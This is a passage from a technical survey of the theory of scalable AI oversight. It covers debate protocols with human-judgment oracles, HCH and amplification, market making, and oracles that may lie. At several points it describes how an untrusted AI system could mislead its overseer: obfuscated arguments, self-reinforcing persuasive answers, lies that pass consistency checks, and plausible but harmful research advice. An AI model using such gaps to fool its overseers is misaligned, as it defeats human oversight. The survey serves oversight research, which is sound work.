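*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reverses the roles by making human judgment the oracle. The ordinary machine M is a set of natural-language instructions, and some of its steps ask the human-judgment oracle H for a yes or no. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The plan is to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their results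 statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" requires human judgment, so if the search returns 400 studies, this step alone needs about 400 human judgments.

The AI systems may also query H, but the model doesn't count those queries, because they stand for a system's own predictions of what a person would say. It counts only the verifier's queries, each of which means asking a real person. The aim is to reach the same verdict as M^H while asking people far less often, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a debate between two AI systems can do this with a constant number of human judgments.

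The change of roles also changes what counts as a right answer. In Hubinger's arrangement, the right answer is a mathematical fact that the human may be unable to find, but when human judgment is the oracle, it is whatever M would output if people answered all of its queries. This suits tasks such as drafting a contract, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues take human judgment to define correctness. However, if people would all overlook the same flaw in a study, their verdict still counts as correct in this model.

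A human oracle rules out some of the strongest methods for checking a prover. The proof that IP equals PSPACE rewrites a computation as polynomials and has the verifier evaluate them at random numbers. A person can judge whether a study is flawed, but can't give a judgment when the variable that stood for "flawed" or "sound" takes the value 17. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) makes the general point that classical interactive proofs need a mathematically defined computation, and that oversight often involves a black box such as human judgment or the web.

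### A second oracle for the machine

With human judgment as the only oracle, the AI systems can be faster than people but can't answer any question that people can't judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) adds a stronger oracle, D, which represents what the AI systems can judge in one step. Both D and the human oracle, H, can answer yes, no, or "I don't know", written ⊥. H answers ⊥ whenever D does, so D can answer every question that H can. D also answers yes or no to some questions on which H answers ⊥.

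If D were unrelated to H, an overseer with access only to H could do nothing useful with D's answers. The model therefore assumes that a program using only H can reproduce D's answer to any question z in about c(|z|) human-judgeable steps, where |z| is the length of the question and c is a function that gives the number of steps for that length.

Suppose an AI system solves a problem in t steps, each of which queries D with a question of length t, and c(|z|) equals |z|. Writing out every step in human-judgeable form takes t × t steps, or a million for t = 1,000. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider a shortcut in which one AI system writes out its 1,000 steps, an opponent picks one to dispute, and the first system expands only that one into 1,000 human-judgeable steps. The opponent then picks one of these, and a person judges it. The first system writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. If D's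 answers depend on a weaker machine oracle, which in turn depends on H, three rounds replace a billion steps with 3,000. The opponent must be able to identify which step to dispute, so the shortcut fails on obfuscated arguments, in which neither system can locate the error.

### How large the gap can be

Brown-Cohen and Irving use the extended Church–Turing thesis to answer the objection that some of an AI system's computations have no form that humans can judge. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and the AI system's work are both computations, so on this view the number of human steps needed to reproduce the system's work is at most a polynomial in the number of steps the system took. Large quantum computers would probably violate the thesis, but today's AI systems run on ordinary chips.

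Brown-Cohen and Irving accept a weaker form of the objection, because a polynomial slowdown can be enormous. They mention n^100 as a possibility, and suggest that a model might learn shortcuts in training that, written out in steps a human can judge, are as long as the training data. Much smaller exponents are already impractical. The table is for an AI computation of a million steps, assuming the system can write 1,000 human-judgeable steps a second and a person can check one a minute.

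| Human-judgeable steps for t AI steps | Number when t is a million | Time for the AI system to write them | Time for one person to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 10^6 | 17 minutes | 2 years |
| t² | 10^12 | 32 years | 2 million years |
| t³ | 10^18 | 32 million years | 2 trillion years |

Debate removes most of the checking, but in the protocol with one oracle the honest system still has to write the whole transcript. This is why Brown-Cohen and Irving wanted a recursive protocol that expands only the disputed steps.

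The thesis also supports less than the two-oracle model assumes. A person could check every multiplication inside a neural network, in a number of steps proportional to the work the network did. The check would show that the network produced its answer, but not that the answer is right. An overseer needs a transcript whose steps are reasons for the conclusion, and no result about simulating one machine on another guarantees that such a transcript exists. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras name this as a key limitation of their theorems, which apply only if the AI systems can write out reasoning that people could judge correct through careful and possibly very long analysis.

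### Questions with no agreed program

The human-oracle models also need an agreed program to start from. Irving described this assumption in 2025 as a resource-intensive machine M with access to a human oracle. M would give a safe answer if it were run in full, and the protocol exists only to avoid doing so. The version that counts the bits a judge must inspect also assumes a fixed function that all parties know.

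Many real questions come without such a program. One example is whether a submarine built from a given blueprint will stay watertight at a depth of one kilometre. An engineer with a trusted physics simulator has a program for each level of detail, but the finest simulation might take thousands of years to run, and nobody has agreed which coarser one is good enough to answer the question. Two opposing AI systems could each name a level of detail beyond which it claims the simulator will always support its side. The engineer would then run the simulator, or hold a debate about its output, at the finer of the two levels. This works only if the results stabilise as the detail increases, and someone still has to trust the simulator. It doesn't work for questions that have no simulator, such as whether a research direction is promising.

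Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras partly address this by letting the AI system supply the plan. The researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and the system returns a plan with a justification for each step. The justified plan serves as a witness, so M now only has to check that every step is clearly correct and then carry out the plan. People no longer have to agree on a method beforehand, but they must be able to recognise a good one.

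In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let the systems choose how to split a claim into smaller claims during the debate. The parties still agree at the start on a rule for combining the answers, for example that a modelling assumption is justified if most of the correct published papers support it. Someone who rejects that rule has no reason to accept the verdict. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol for this class of problems can do substantially better while it treats human judgment as a black box, and they conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption.

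The researchers who built these models concede much of the criticism. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras write that their theorems cover computations a person could have verified by reading the whole transcript, and they leave open how to go beyond that. They also grant that AI systems may predict human judgments less well than the model assumes, and that those judgments are likely to contain errors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where Irving works, lists related gaps in its research agenda. According to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, current theorems guarantee nothing for problems with no perfect answer, where "the debate could output anything". Its example is research advice, which has many acceptable answers, so a system with aims of its own could pick one that looks as good as the others but does harm later.

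## Overseers who consult models trained on their own answers

The oracle model applies most literally when the overseer consults an AI system that learns from the overseer's own answers. The overseer uses the system to answer harder questions than before, and the system then learns from those answers too.

### A human who consults copies of himself

*Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano first posted in 2016, describes the ideal form of this arrangement. A person named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this arrangement HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", and considered it the best precise definition he knew of a person's enlightened judgment.

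If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, no copy ever does any work. HCH helps only if he asks easier questions than the one he received. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide thinking into small tasks, gives an example in its overview *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, where a person has to multiply 351 by 5,019. The person asks for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, gets 1,505,700 and 250,950, and then asks for the sum of these two numbers and 5,019, which is 1,761,669. A mathematician could similarly ask for proofs of three lemmas that would together settle a conjecture, and the copies could split the lemmas further.

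A reader asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten questions. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it could start without calculus and reach general relativity, at least if people could also refer to texts too long to read, but added that most people were less optimistic.

Nobody can run HCH, but a training method called imitative amplification aims at it. The trainers pick a question q, let the human H answer it with help from the current model M, and adjust M to make that answer more likely. H(q, M) stands for the answer that H gives to q while consulting M. Training reduces the loss

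L = −E[log M(H(q, M) | q)]

where M(a | q) is the probability that M gives answer a to question q, and E is the average over questions. If H always responds in the same way to the same question and the same help, the loss can fall to zero. It does so when M(q) = H(q, M) for every q, which makes M a fixed point: a human with M's help gives the same answers as M alone. A real model of this kind can't be more capable than the learning method behind it, and Christiano doubted that a system trained to predict the human would even match that method's full capability.

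### The definition and the corrected list

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), which compares training proposals, defines a proposal as accessing a complexity class C if, for every problem in C, the overseer H has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer every instance correctly. H must carry out the strategy in polynomial time but may use the model M as an oracle.

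A strategy fails if even one optimal model gives wrong answers, because training might produce that model.

The original list put imitative amplification without pointers, known as weak HCH, in PSPACE. Hubinger soon corrected this in a July 2020 post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, crediting Sam Eisenstat with help on the proof. The corrected results for proposals in which H consults or trains a single answering model are as follows.

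| Training proposal | H's part in it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Answers questions without help, and M learns the answers | P |
| Imitative amplification (weak HCH) | Answers with M's help, and M learns the answers | EXP |
| Approval-based amplification | Scores M's answers with M's help, and M learns to score well | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | Scores answers with M's help; a second model learns the scores, and M learns to please it | EXP |
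| Market making | Answers after reading an argument from an adversary, and M learns to predict the answer | EXP |
| Imitative amplification with pointers (strong HCH) | As in weak HCH, but can pass on references to texts too large to read | R |
| Market making with pointers | As in market making, with the same references | R |

The list also places debate in PSPACE and debate with cross-examination in NEXP. All the proofs give lower bounds, so a proposal might reach a larger class than the one listed, except that imitation of a polynomial-time human stays in P. The argument for imitation also covers the two scoring methods, because if H scores each answer by how close it is to the one H would have given, the model that imitates H gets the best score.

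### Short questions about a very long computation

In Hubinger's first strategy for weak HCH, H carried out one step of a Turing machine and asked M how the machine would finish from there. Each question contained the whole tape, which H had to copy in polynomial time, so the strategy worked only for machines that use a polynomial amount of tape. The problems such machines can solve make up the class PSPACE.

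In the corrected strategy, H asks about one cell of the tape at a time. Suppose a machine T decides an instance of a problem in at most 2^100 steps. Its tape may hold more symbols than anyone could write down, but the number 2^100 has only 31 digits, so the question "what is in cell 7 at time 2^100?" fits on one line. More generally, a step number as large as 2^(n^k) has about n^k binary digits, which H can write in polynomial time.

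The answer to such a question gives the symbol in the cell, and also T's state if the reading head is there. H works it out by a fixed rule:

- For time 0, H looks at the input. The first cells hold its symbols, all others are blank, and the head is at cell 1 in the starting state.
- For any later time t, H asks M what was in cells i − 1, i and i + 1 at time t − 1, then applies T's table of rules. The head moves at most one cell per step, so no other cell can affect the answer.

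For example, suppose T's table contains the rule "in state q, on reading 1, write 0, move right and enter state r", and H has to say what is in cell 7 at time 2^100. According to M, one step earlier the head was at cell 6 in state q, cell 6 held a 1, and cells 7 and 8 each held a 0. So the head wrote a 0 in cell 6 and moved to cell 7. H answers that cell 7 holds a 0 and that the head is there in state r.

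We can design T so that, once it has decided, it returns its head to cell 1 and stays there. To get the verdict, H also asks what is in cell 1 at time 2^100 and accepts if T is in its accepting state. Hubinger's version counts cells from the position of the head, so T doesn't need to return to cell 1, but the rule for H is more complicated.

An optimal M gives the same answers as H. At time 0, H doesn't consult M, so M has to be right about every cell. If M is right about every cell at one time, then H is right about every cell at the next, and so is M, because it matches H. This continues up to time 2^100, so the verdict is correct. Each person in this process asks at most three questions and looks up at most one rule.

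Copies of Hugh could not do the same work in practice. Each would consult three others, so after 20 steps the lowest level would contain 3^20 copies, or about 3.5 billion, answering only 41 different questions. M needs just one answer to each question, however many copies would have asked it.

The limit on question length also explains why this kind of strategy can't solve problems outside EXP. If the length of every question must be polynomial in the length of the original, there are at most exponentially many questions. As long as every chain of questions ends, an ordinary program can answer them all in exponential time, starting with those that depend on no others.

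### Texts too large to read

Strong HCH removes this limit with pointers. A pointer is a label for a piece of text, which H can pass on without opening. If H opens it, H sees a short passage that may contain further pointers. A book, for example, can be represented as one sentence and a pointer to the rest. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items, which is too long to communicate to a person in a 15-minute session. With pointers, the person receives only a label for the list and can open it a few items at a time.

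Pointers make Hubinger's first strategy workable by removing the need to include the whole tape in each question. H now receives T's state, the symbol under the head, a pointer to everything on the left and a pointer to everything on the right. To move the head one cell to the right, H opens the right-hand pointer to find the next symbol and a pointer to what lies beyond it. H then makes a new left-hand text from the symbol just written and a pointer to the old left-hand text. This takes the same small effort whether the tape has ten cells or 10^100, so H can supervise any machine that always halts, and the strategy therefore reaches R, the class of all decidable problems.

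The strategy does not extend to machines that may run for ever. When asked for T's verdict from one configuration, H repeats M's answer for the next. If T never stops, a model that answers "accept" for every configuration therefore matches H perfectly, and so does a model that always answers "reject". The argument by induction fails because it works back from T's last step, which doesn't exist if T never stops.

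### Market making

In market making, M predicts what H will conclude, and a second model, the adversary, searches for the argument that will change M's prediction the most. The prediction is like a market price, and the adversary is like a trader who profits by moving it. Training should stop changing M once no argument can move its prediction. The developers then discard the adversary and keep M.

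Suppose H is asked for the sum of 3, 9, 4, 1, 12, 6, 2 and 8 but can add only two numbers at a time. H accepts an argument only if it cites M's predictions for the two halves of a list and adds them correctly. The adversary can point out that M predicts 17 for the first four numbers and 28 for the last four, which makes 45. If M had predicted anything else for the whole list, this argument would have changed its prediction. M's predictions for the halves have to be right for the same reason, and so on down to single numbers, which H can read. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* applies this reasoning to the steps of a Turing machine, where H accepts only arguments that cite M's prediction about an earlier step or about a configuration closer to the end.

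The proof depends on H ignoring every other kind of argument. Here the adversary could also say that two of the numbers are 12 and 9, which average 10.5, so eight such numbers come to 84. A person who found this persuasive would reward the adversary for choosing unrepresentative examples. If H could be argued out of any answer, including the right one, M's prediction may never settle. Christiano saw a similar tension in HCH, where a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

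*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models that trade by adding evidence or reasoning steps. It presents the method as an alternative to debate that turns truth seeking into "an equilibrium of incentives", and allows for traders that cannot see earlier rounds, to prevent long-term manipulation. Hubinger's theorem supports the claim about incentives only if H accepts the right arguments and the market has reached its equilibrium, and it doesn't show that training reaches that equilibrium.

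### More than one model can match the human

M can agree perfectly with H and still be wrong. Suppose study B replicated study A, and H judges each study sound exactly when M says the other is sound. A model that calls both studies sound matches H exactly, and so does a model that calls both unsound. Both models have the same loss, although at most one of them is right.

In the discussion of *Humans Consulting HCH*, the commenter cousin_it described a more troubling case, in which an answer persuades any human who reads it to give the same answer. Once M gives that answer, H repeats it, so training M on H's answers doesn't change it. Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions when the chains of questions don't end. He thought people would have to work to rule out a bad solution, and he would not count on a training method to find the good one.

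Hubinger's definition accounts for this by requiring every optimal model to be right, and each proof meets the requirement with a strategy in which H asks successively simpler questions until it reaches one it can check alone. For example, H answers a question about time t by asking about time t − 1, and a question about a long list by asking about shorter ones. This ordering is easy to find for arithmetic, but it is much less clear which questions are simpler than "is this research direction promising?", or how H could make sure that none of them leads back to the original question.

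### Models that fall short of the optimum

The theorems concern only optimal models, and an almost optimal model can still get the verdict wrong. Suppose M answers wrongly about one cell at time 50 but otherwise answers exactly as H would with M's help. H relies on the wrong answer, M gives the same answers as H, and the error can spread to the verdict. M and H disagree on only one of the roughly 10^60 questions that the verdict at time 2^100 may depend on, so trainers who picked questions at random would almost certainly never pick that one.

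This happens because the loss compares M's answers with H's, which are only as good as the help H gets. H could answer the question about time 51 correctly only if M were right about time 50.

A reader of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that nobody can build an optimal model under these proposals, because it would solve problems outside P and physical machines can't. On this argument, safety arguments that concern only optimal models don't apply to anything people can build. When weak HCH was listed under PSPACE, applying the argument to it required the unproved assumption that PSPACE is larger than P. The corrected result lists it under EXP, which is known to contain problems outside P, so that assumption is no longer needed.

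Another reader replied that computers do solve problems outside P when the inputs are small. This is true, but H then gains little by consulting M. The result of a 1,000-step computation depends on about a million questions about cells, and a model could learn to answer all of them, but anyone with a computer could also just run the 1,000 steps. When the inputs are large enough that H needs M, a model that answered every question correctly would have to do the exponential work or find a shortcut, and for some problems in EXP no shortcut makes the work polynomial.

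Hubinger accepted that arguments about the optimum may not carry over to real models, but he didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the proposals, since researchers could look for guarantees that hold short of the optimum. He described the proofs as something like analogies that indicate how powerful the proposals are in theory. A commenter compared them to proofs that a reinforcement learning algorithm finds the best policy given unlimited data and computing power. Real training never meets those conditions, but the commenter still trusted an algorithm more if it had such a proof. Such a proof seems a fair reason to prefer one proposal to another, but it gives no reason to trust the answers of a particular trained model.

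### The polynomial-time human

People can't do everything in P, and they can solve small cases of problems that are probably outside it. This matters little for H's work in the proof about cells, since anyone can look up three symbols in a table. But it does matter that a problem is in P if a fast program for it exists, even if nobody has found one.

One commenter gave the example of calculating a wind turbine's efficiency from its design. Engineers might have no good method for this until an AI system invents one and runs it. The calculation was always in P, so the engineers gained nothing in terms of complexity classes, even though the AI system provided the method they lacked.

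Hubinger's strategies require the opposite kind of knowledge. H needs T's table of rules, so the overseer must already have a program for the problem and lack only the time to run it. This requirement is less restrictive because T can be a brute-force search. H could ask whether any string of up to 1,000 symbols is a valid proof of a theorem, with a T that tries them all. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives about 10^1477 strings of full length, but step numbers of around 1,500 digits still fit on a page. H then needs to know how to check a proof but not how to find one. For questions without an agreed program, such as whether a piece of research advice is good, H has no such T.

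Under these conditions, the theorems show that a weak overseer's answers can determine the answers to much harder questions. Nobody needs to give M the verdict of a computation with 2^100 steps, because only one verdict is consistent with H's rule for single steps. Plain imitation lacks this property, even with a better model or longer training, because the model can learn only the human's unaided answers.

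The strategy works even when some of T's steps require human judgment, where the algebraic methods behind interactive proofs can fail. Suppose T writes each question for a person in the first 1,000 cells of its tape, then pauses in a questioning state with its head at cell 1. When H finds T in this state with its head there, H asks M for the contents of those cells, reads the question and gives the judgment that determines T's next step. The computation can be exponentially long, but each question has to be short enough for H to read, and H has to give the same judgment every time that question comes up.

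## An oracle that may lie about anything

The theorems about models trained on their overseer's answers assume that training has worked perfectly. If it hasn't, or if the system has aims of its own, any answer may be false, and the overseer can rely only on what it can check.

The overseer can test a halting oracle's answer by running the program. If the program stops, the overseer has confirmed a true "it halts" or caught a false "it never halts". If it never stops, the overseer waits forever, without confirming a true "it never halts" or catching a false "it halts". The false count in the example of the seven programs leaves the overseer waiting in the same way.

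### No gain without a time limit

Suppose the overseer's machine M must reach the right verdict on every question, whatever its oracle answers. Then M must be right even with an oracle that always answers "no". Replacing each of M's queries with the answer "no" gives an ordinary program that reaches the same verdicts, so M can decide only computable problems.

A less demanding overseer might let M run forever when the oracle lies, as long as M never gives a wrong verdict and always gives the right one when the oracle is truthful. This doesn't help either, because an ordinary program can run M on every finite pattern of answers in parallel and adopt the first verdict any run reaches. That verdict is right, because some oracle would give exactly those answers and M is never wrong with any oracle. Some run must reach a verdict, because the truthful answers are among the patterns.

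The gatekeeper who must keep programs from opening the safe could still ask an untrusted system for a proof, from agreed axioms, that a program will never open it. The gatekeeper would check each step and run the program only if the proof holds. An ordinary program could find the same proofs by checking all possible texts in order of length. The untrusted system may save an enormous amount of time, but it doesn't let the gatekeeper approve any program beyond those this search would eventually prove safe.

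### Answers that never contradict each other

An overseer who cannot check an answer directly may still be able to check whether it is consistent with the other answers. Suppose a program generates an endless list of such checks, each involving finitely many yes-or-no answers. Logicians call the set of oracles that pass every check a Π⁰₁ class.

The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. The oracle answers "true" or "false" to every statement of arithmetic. To pass the checks, it must accept every axiom, accept exactly one of each statement and its negation, and never accept statements from which someone can derive a contradiction. The statements it accepts then form a completion of Peano arithmetic, a consistent theory that contains the axioms and settles every statement. Truthful answers pass the checks, but no program can produce answers that do,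 which is why *Taking the path computably travelled* (2019) uses these completions as an example of a Π⁰₁ class with no computable member. An AI system that gave a fixed answer to every statement of arithmetic would therefore fail a check, though perhaps only on statements that nobody will ever ask about. It could avoid this by declining to answer some statements.

Some false oracles pass too. Let p be a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds one. The axioms are consistent, so p never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms cannot prove this. Some passing oracle therefore answers that p halts. If the overseer asks whether p halts within a given number of steps, this oracle answers "no" for every number the overseer can name. These answers don't contradict the claim that p halts eventually, so the overseer never catches the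 lie.

An oracle that passes every check can't tell the opposite lie, that a halting program never halts. When a program halts, the record of its computation yields a proof from the axioms that it halts, so an oracle that denied it halts would fail a check. If the overseer knew that an oracle passed every check, it could trust the answer "it never halts" but would have to doubt "it halts". At any time, though, the overseer has made only finitely many checks, and a later one may still refute an answer that has passed so far.

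A guarantee that the oracle passes every check adds little when the overseer doesn't know which passing oracle it has. Suppose M gives the right verdict on every question with every passing oracle. Number the oracle's possible questions and draw a tree that splits into "yes" and "no" at each one, cutting off a branch as soon as it fails a check. Now take any question for M. If there were uncut branches of every finite length on which M had not reached the right verdict, then by compactness there would be an infinite uncut branch on which M never reaches it. That branch would be a passing oracle, which contradicts the assumption. So from some length on, M reaches the right verdict on every uncut branch. An ordinary program can grow the tree until all uncut branches give the same verdict and then report it, so the problem is computable.

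This argument uses one machine for all passing oracles. Even if the overseer can use a different machine for each oracle, for any noncomputable problem C, some passing oracle does not let the overseer solve C. This follows from the cone avoidance theorem, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972. As stated in *Milliken's tree theorem and its applications* (2020), the theorem is that every nonempty Π⁰₁ class has a member that does not compute C. It also covers an overseer who already has a trusted oracle X, provided that X alone does not decide C.

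*Π⁰₁ Classes, Peano Arithmetic, Randomness, and Computable Domination* (Diamondstone, Dzhafarov and Soare, 2010) proves the theorem by cutting the tree further, one oracle machine at a time. For each machine, there is a question about C that the machine answers wrongly or not at all on infinitely many of the remaining branches. Otherwise, for every question, all sufficiently long branches would lead the machine to the right answer, and C would be computable. The proof then keeps only the branches on which the machine fails and moves on to the next machine. By compactness, at least one infinite branch survives all the cuts, and no machine can decide C with that branch as its oracle.

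Jockusch and Soare's low basis theorem, from the same year, shows how weak a passing oracle can be. Every nonempty Π⁰₁ class has a member whose jump has degree **0**′, the lowest degree a jump can have. The proof again goes through the oracle machines in turn, this time asking whether infinitely many remaining branches keep a given machine running. If so, the proof keeps only those branches; if not, the machine halts with every remaining oracle. A halting oracle can answer each of these questions, so it can carry out the construction. Since the halting oracle's own jump has degree **0**″, the constructed oracle is strictly weaker. So an oracle can answer every question of arithmetic without contradicting itself and still not let the overseer decide which programs halt.

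*The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) warns against concluding that completions of Peano arithmetic contain no noncomputable information. These completions help with problems that have many acceptable solutions. Suppose the overseer must label every program 0 or 1, and the label has to be right only for programs that halt with output 0 or 1. No program can do this, because one could write another program that computes its own label and outputs the opposite. An overseer with any completion as its oracle can ask whether the program outputs 1, then label it 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The axioms settle this question for every program that outputs 0 or 1, so the label is right wherever it has to be. More generally, according to *On the Uniform Computational Content of Computability Theory* (2015), an oracle of this kind can find an infinite branch in any computable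 tree of yes-or-no choices that has one.

### Answers of unlimited size

The compactness argument needs a limit on the possible answers to each question. According to *A Survey of Muchnik and Medvedev degrees* (2010), the answers may be numbers instead of yes or no, but a program must be able to compute an upper bound on the answer to each question.

Without such a bound, consistency checks can single out a noncomputable oracle. Suppose the overseer asks how many steps a program takes to halt, and the oracle must answer 0 if it never does. The overseer can check any positive number by running the program for that many steps, and an answer of 0 fails as soon as the program halts. Only the truthful oracle passes all these checks, and it solves the halting problem. The earlier lie about p no longer works, because the oracle has to give a number that the overseer can check. If the overseer could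 compute an upper bound on the number of steps, it could run the program up to that bound and would not need the oracle.

Lists of checks that only one oracle passes can reach much further, to every problem in the sequence of jumps **0**′, **0**″, **0**‴ and many beyond it, by a result used in *The Effective Theory of Borel Equivalence Relations* (2009). This doesn't contradict the finding that an untrusted oracle adds nothing, because the overseer still needs a guarantee that the oracle passes infinitely many checks. Without that guarantee, any answer of 0 may be a lie the overseer has not yet discovered.

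### Oracles that can only save time

An untrusted oracle can be useful to an overseer with limited time, as Uwe Schöning showed in the 1980s with robust oracle machines. *Relativized Helping Operators* (Cintioli, 2005) describes the situation Schöning had in mind, in which the roles are the reverse of those in AI oversight. A machine asks a human operator for help, and the operator may be wrong. Good advice should make the machine faster, and bad advice should not make its output wrong.

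An oracle machine M is robust if it halts and gives the same verdicts with every oracle. An oracle A helps M if M^A runs in polynomial time. With other oracles, M may take far longer to reach the same verdicts. Cintioli and Silvestri (1997) write in *Revisiting a result of Ko* that the oracle serves "only for possibly speeding up the computation".

Schöning proved that the problems for which some oracle helps some robust machine are exactly those in both NP and coNP. These are the problems in which every "yes" and every "no" answer has a witness that a program can check in polynomial time.

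- Suppose A helps a robust machine M to decide a problem. The witness for an input is the list of answers that A gives while M works on it. Since M^A runs in polynomial time, the list is short. To check it, run M with the listed answers, and reject the list if M doesn't finish in the allotted time or if the list answers the same question in two ways. Any verdict M reaches is right, even if someone made the list up, because some oracle gives those answers and M is right with every oracle. This works for "yes" and "no" alike.
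- Conversely, suppose every "yes" and every "no" has a witness. M asks the oracle for one, bit by bit, and checks the result. If the witness is valid, M gives the verdict it supports. If not, M goes through all possible witnesses until it finds a valid one. M is therefore right with every oracle, and it is fast with any oracle that supplies valid witnesses.

The proof holds however powerful the oracle is. With an oracle for time-limited halting, an overseer who can trust the answers can solve every problem in EXP, but one who can't trust them can solve only the problems in NP ∩ coNP, which complexity theorists expect to be a much smaller class. Even a halting oracle would not let the overseer without trust solve more. An oracle for an NP problem is enough to solve everything in NP ∩ coNP, because the question "does some valid witness begin with these bits?" is in NP.

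Cintioli and Silvestri call the problems in NP ∩ coNP but not in P a "quite narrow and little known domain". Ker-I Ko widened the domain in 1987 by requiring the oracle to make M fast only when the answer is "yes". M must still be right with every oracle. Under this definition, the problems an oracle can help with are exactly those in NP.

For example, suppose M must find out whether a formula with 100 variables can be made true by some choice of true or false for each variable. If the oracle supplies such a choice, M can substitute it into the formula and accept at once. If there is no such choice, even an honest oracle can't supply one, and M must try all 2^100 possibilities. An overseer who asks an AI system to look for security flaws in a program is in a similar position. The system can support a report of a flaw with an input that triggers it, but if it reports that there are no flaws,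 the overseer can't tell whether the report is true unless the system also supplies a proof.

### Factoring

In factoring, both yes and no answers have witnesses that M can check. Suppose M must decide whether a number N has a divisor between 2 and k. It asks the oracle for all the prime factors of N, then checks that they multiply to N and that each is prime. A polynomial-time test for primality has existed since 2002. If both checks succeed, the list must be right, because every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes. M then compares the smallest factor with k. If either check fails, M ignores the list and tries dividing N by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to k.

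Let N be 1,001 and k be 10. The right answer is yes, because 7 divides 1,001.

| Factors offered | Result of the checks | What M does |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 11, 13 | The product is 1,001 and all three are prime | Answers yes at once, because 7 is below 10 |
| 7, 11, 17 | The product is 1,309 | Searches from 2 upwards, finds 7 and answers yes |
| 11, 91 | The product is 1,001, but 91 is not prime | Searches from 2 upwards, finds 7 and answers yes |

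The offer of 11 and 91 shows why M needs both checks. Both numbers divide 1,001 and are above 10, so a machine that checked only the product would have wrongly answered no.

If N has 300 digits, the checks are still quick, but trying every number up to 10^150 would take more than 10^133 years at a billion a second. Much faster methods of finding factors exist, but no published method for ordinary computers is known to run in polynomial time. In practice the overseer would give up and report that it doesn't know. A lying oracle can therefore stop the overseer from reaching a verdict, but can't make it reach a false one.

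An oracle that answers only yes or no can still help M find the factors of N. M asks whether N has a divisor greater than 1 in the lower half of a range, then repeats the question on the half that contains the smallest one. For a 300-digit number, about 1,000 questions are enough to find this divisor, and it is always prime. M then divides N by it and repeats the process. Each question is an instance of the problem M has to decide, so an oracle for a problem can help M solve that same problem. Ko called such problems self-helping, and *The helping hierarchy* (Cintioli and Silvestri, 2001) extends the idea to whole classes.

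If the machine can trust the answers, an oracle for a problem trivially solves that problem. A robust machine also needs a witness, and a system that can tell whether the answer is yes may be unable to produce one. Cintioli notes that, relative to some oracles, NP ∩ coNP contains problems that no oracle from the same class can help solve.

### Checking at random

Robust machines can do more if they may toss coins and have a small chance of error. Arvind, Köbler and Schuler, in *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems*, describe Schöning's idea as a forerunner of interactive proofs. In the randomised version with one-sided help, M must accept a true statement with probability at least 3/4 when it has the right oracle. The probability that it accepts a false statement must be below 1/4 whatever the oracle. M always runs in polynomial time, so it no longer falls back on a slow search.

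These machines correspond exactly to interactive proofs with several provers who may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate during the questioning. A single prover can adapt each answer to the earlier questions, whereas an oracle gives the same answers in whatever order M asks. A second prover makes up for this difference, because the verifier can ask it one of the first prover's questions and compare the answers. An overseer could imitate this by sending questions to separate copies of an AI system, as long as no copy could find out what the others had been asked.

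Interactive proofs with several provers cover all of NEXP, not just PSPACE. M can't read an exponentially long witness, so the honest provers hold it in an encoded form in which any error affects many places, and M checks a few places at random. The oracle still helps only because there is a witness, even though M doesn't read all of it.

The oracle must also contain more information than M could guess. If 20 bits determined all of its answers to M's possible questions, M could try all of the roughly one million possibilities itself. Arvind and colleagues prove that provers whose information grows only logarithmically with the question length add nothing to what a randomised polynomial-time machine can do alone.

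An honest prover may need more ability to prove an answer than to find it. If a NEXP problem has many valid witnesses, the honest provers must all answer from the same one, and the known way to ensure this is for each to find the alphabetically first witness. To prove that a formula is true under every assignment to its variables, the honest prover in the best protocol that Arvind and colleagues cite must be able to solve problems such as whether a formula has an odd number of satisfying assignments. A truthful AI system could therefore know that a claim is true and still be unable to convince the overseer.

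The equality between NEXP and proofs with several provers doesn't relativise, so overseers who rely on human judgment can't count on the gain from random checks. Cintioli points out that the theorems of Schöning and Ko do relativise. If M can also consult a trusted human-judgment oracle H, an untrusted AI system can therefore help it with exactly the problems in NP^H ∩ coNP^H, or in NP^H if the help is one-sided. In the review of caffeine studies, the witness could be a list of the studies with the relevant passages marked, but M would still have to ask people about each of the 400 possible flaws.

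## Oracles that are mostly right

A robust oracle machine has to allow for an oracle that lies every time, but most people and most AI systems are far more reliable. When an oracle errs only sometimes, the overseer's gain depends on how often it errs, and even more on whether its errors are independent, fixed for each question, or chosen by an adversary.

### Independent errors

Suppose each yes-or-no answer is wrong with probability ε, which is below 1/2, and that this chance doesn't depend on any other answer, including earlier answers to the same question. The overseer can then ask the question k times, with k odd, and adopt the majority's answer. The probability that the majority is wrong is at most

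exp(−2k(1/2 − ε)²)

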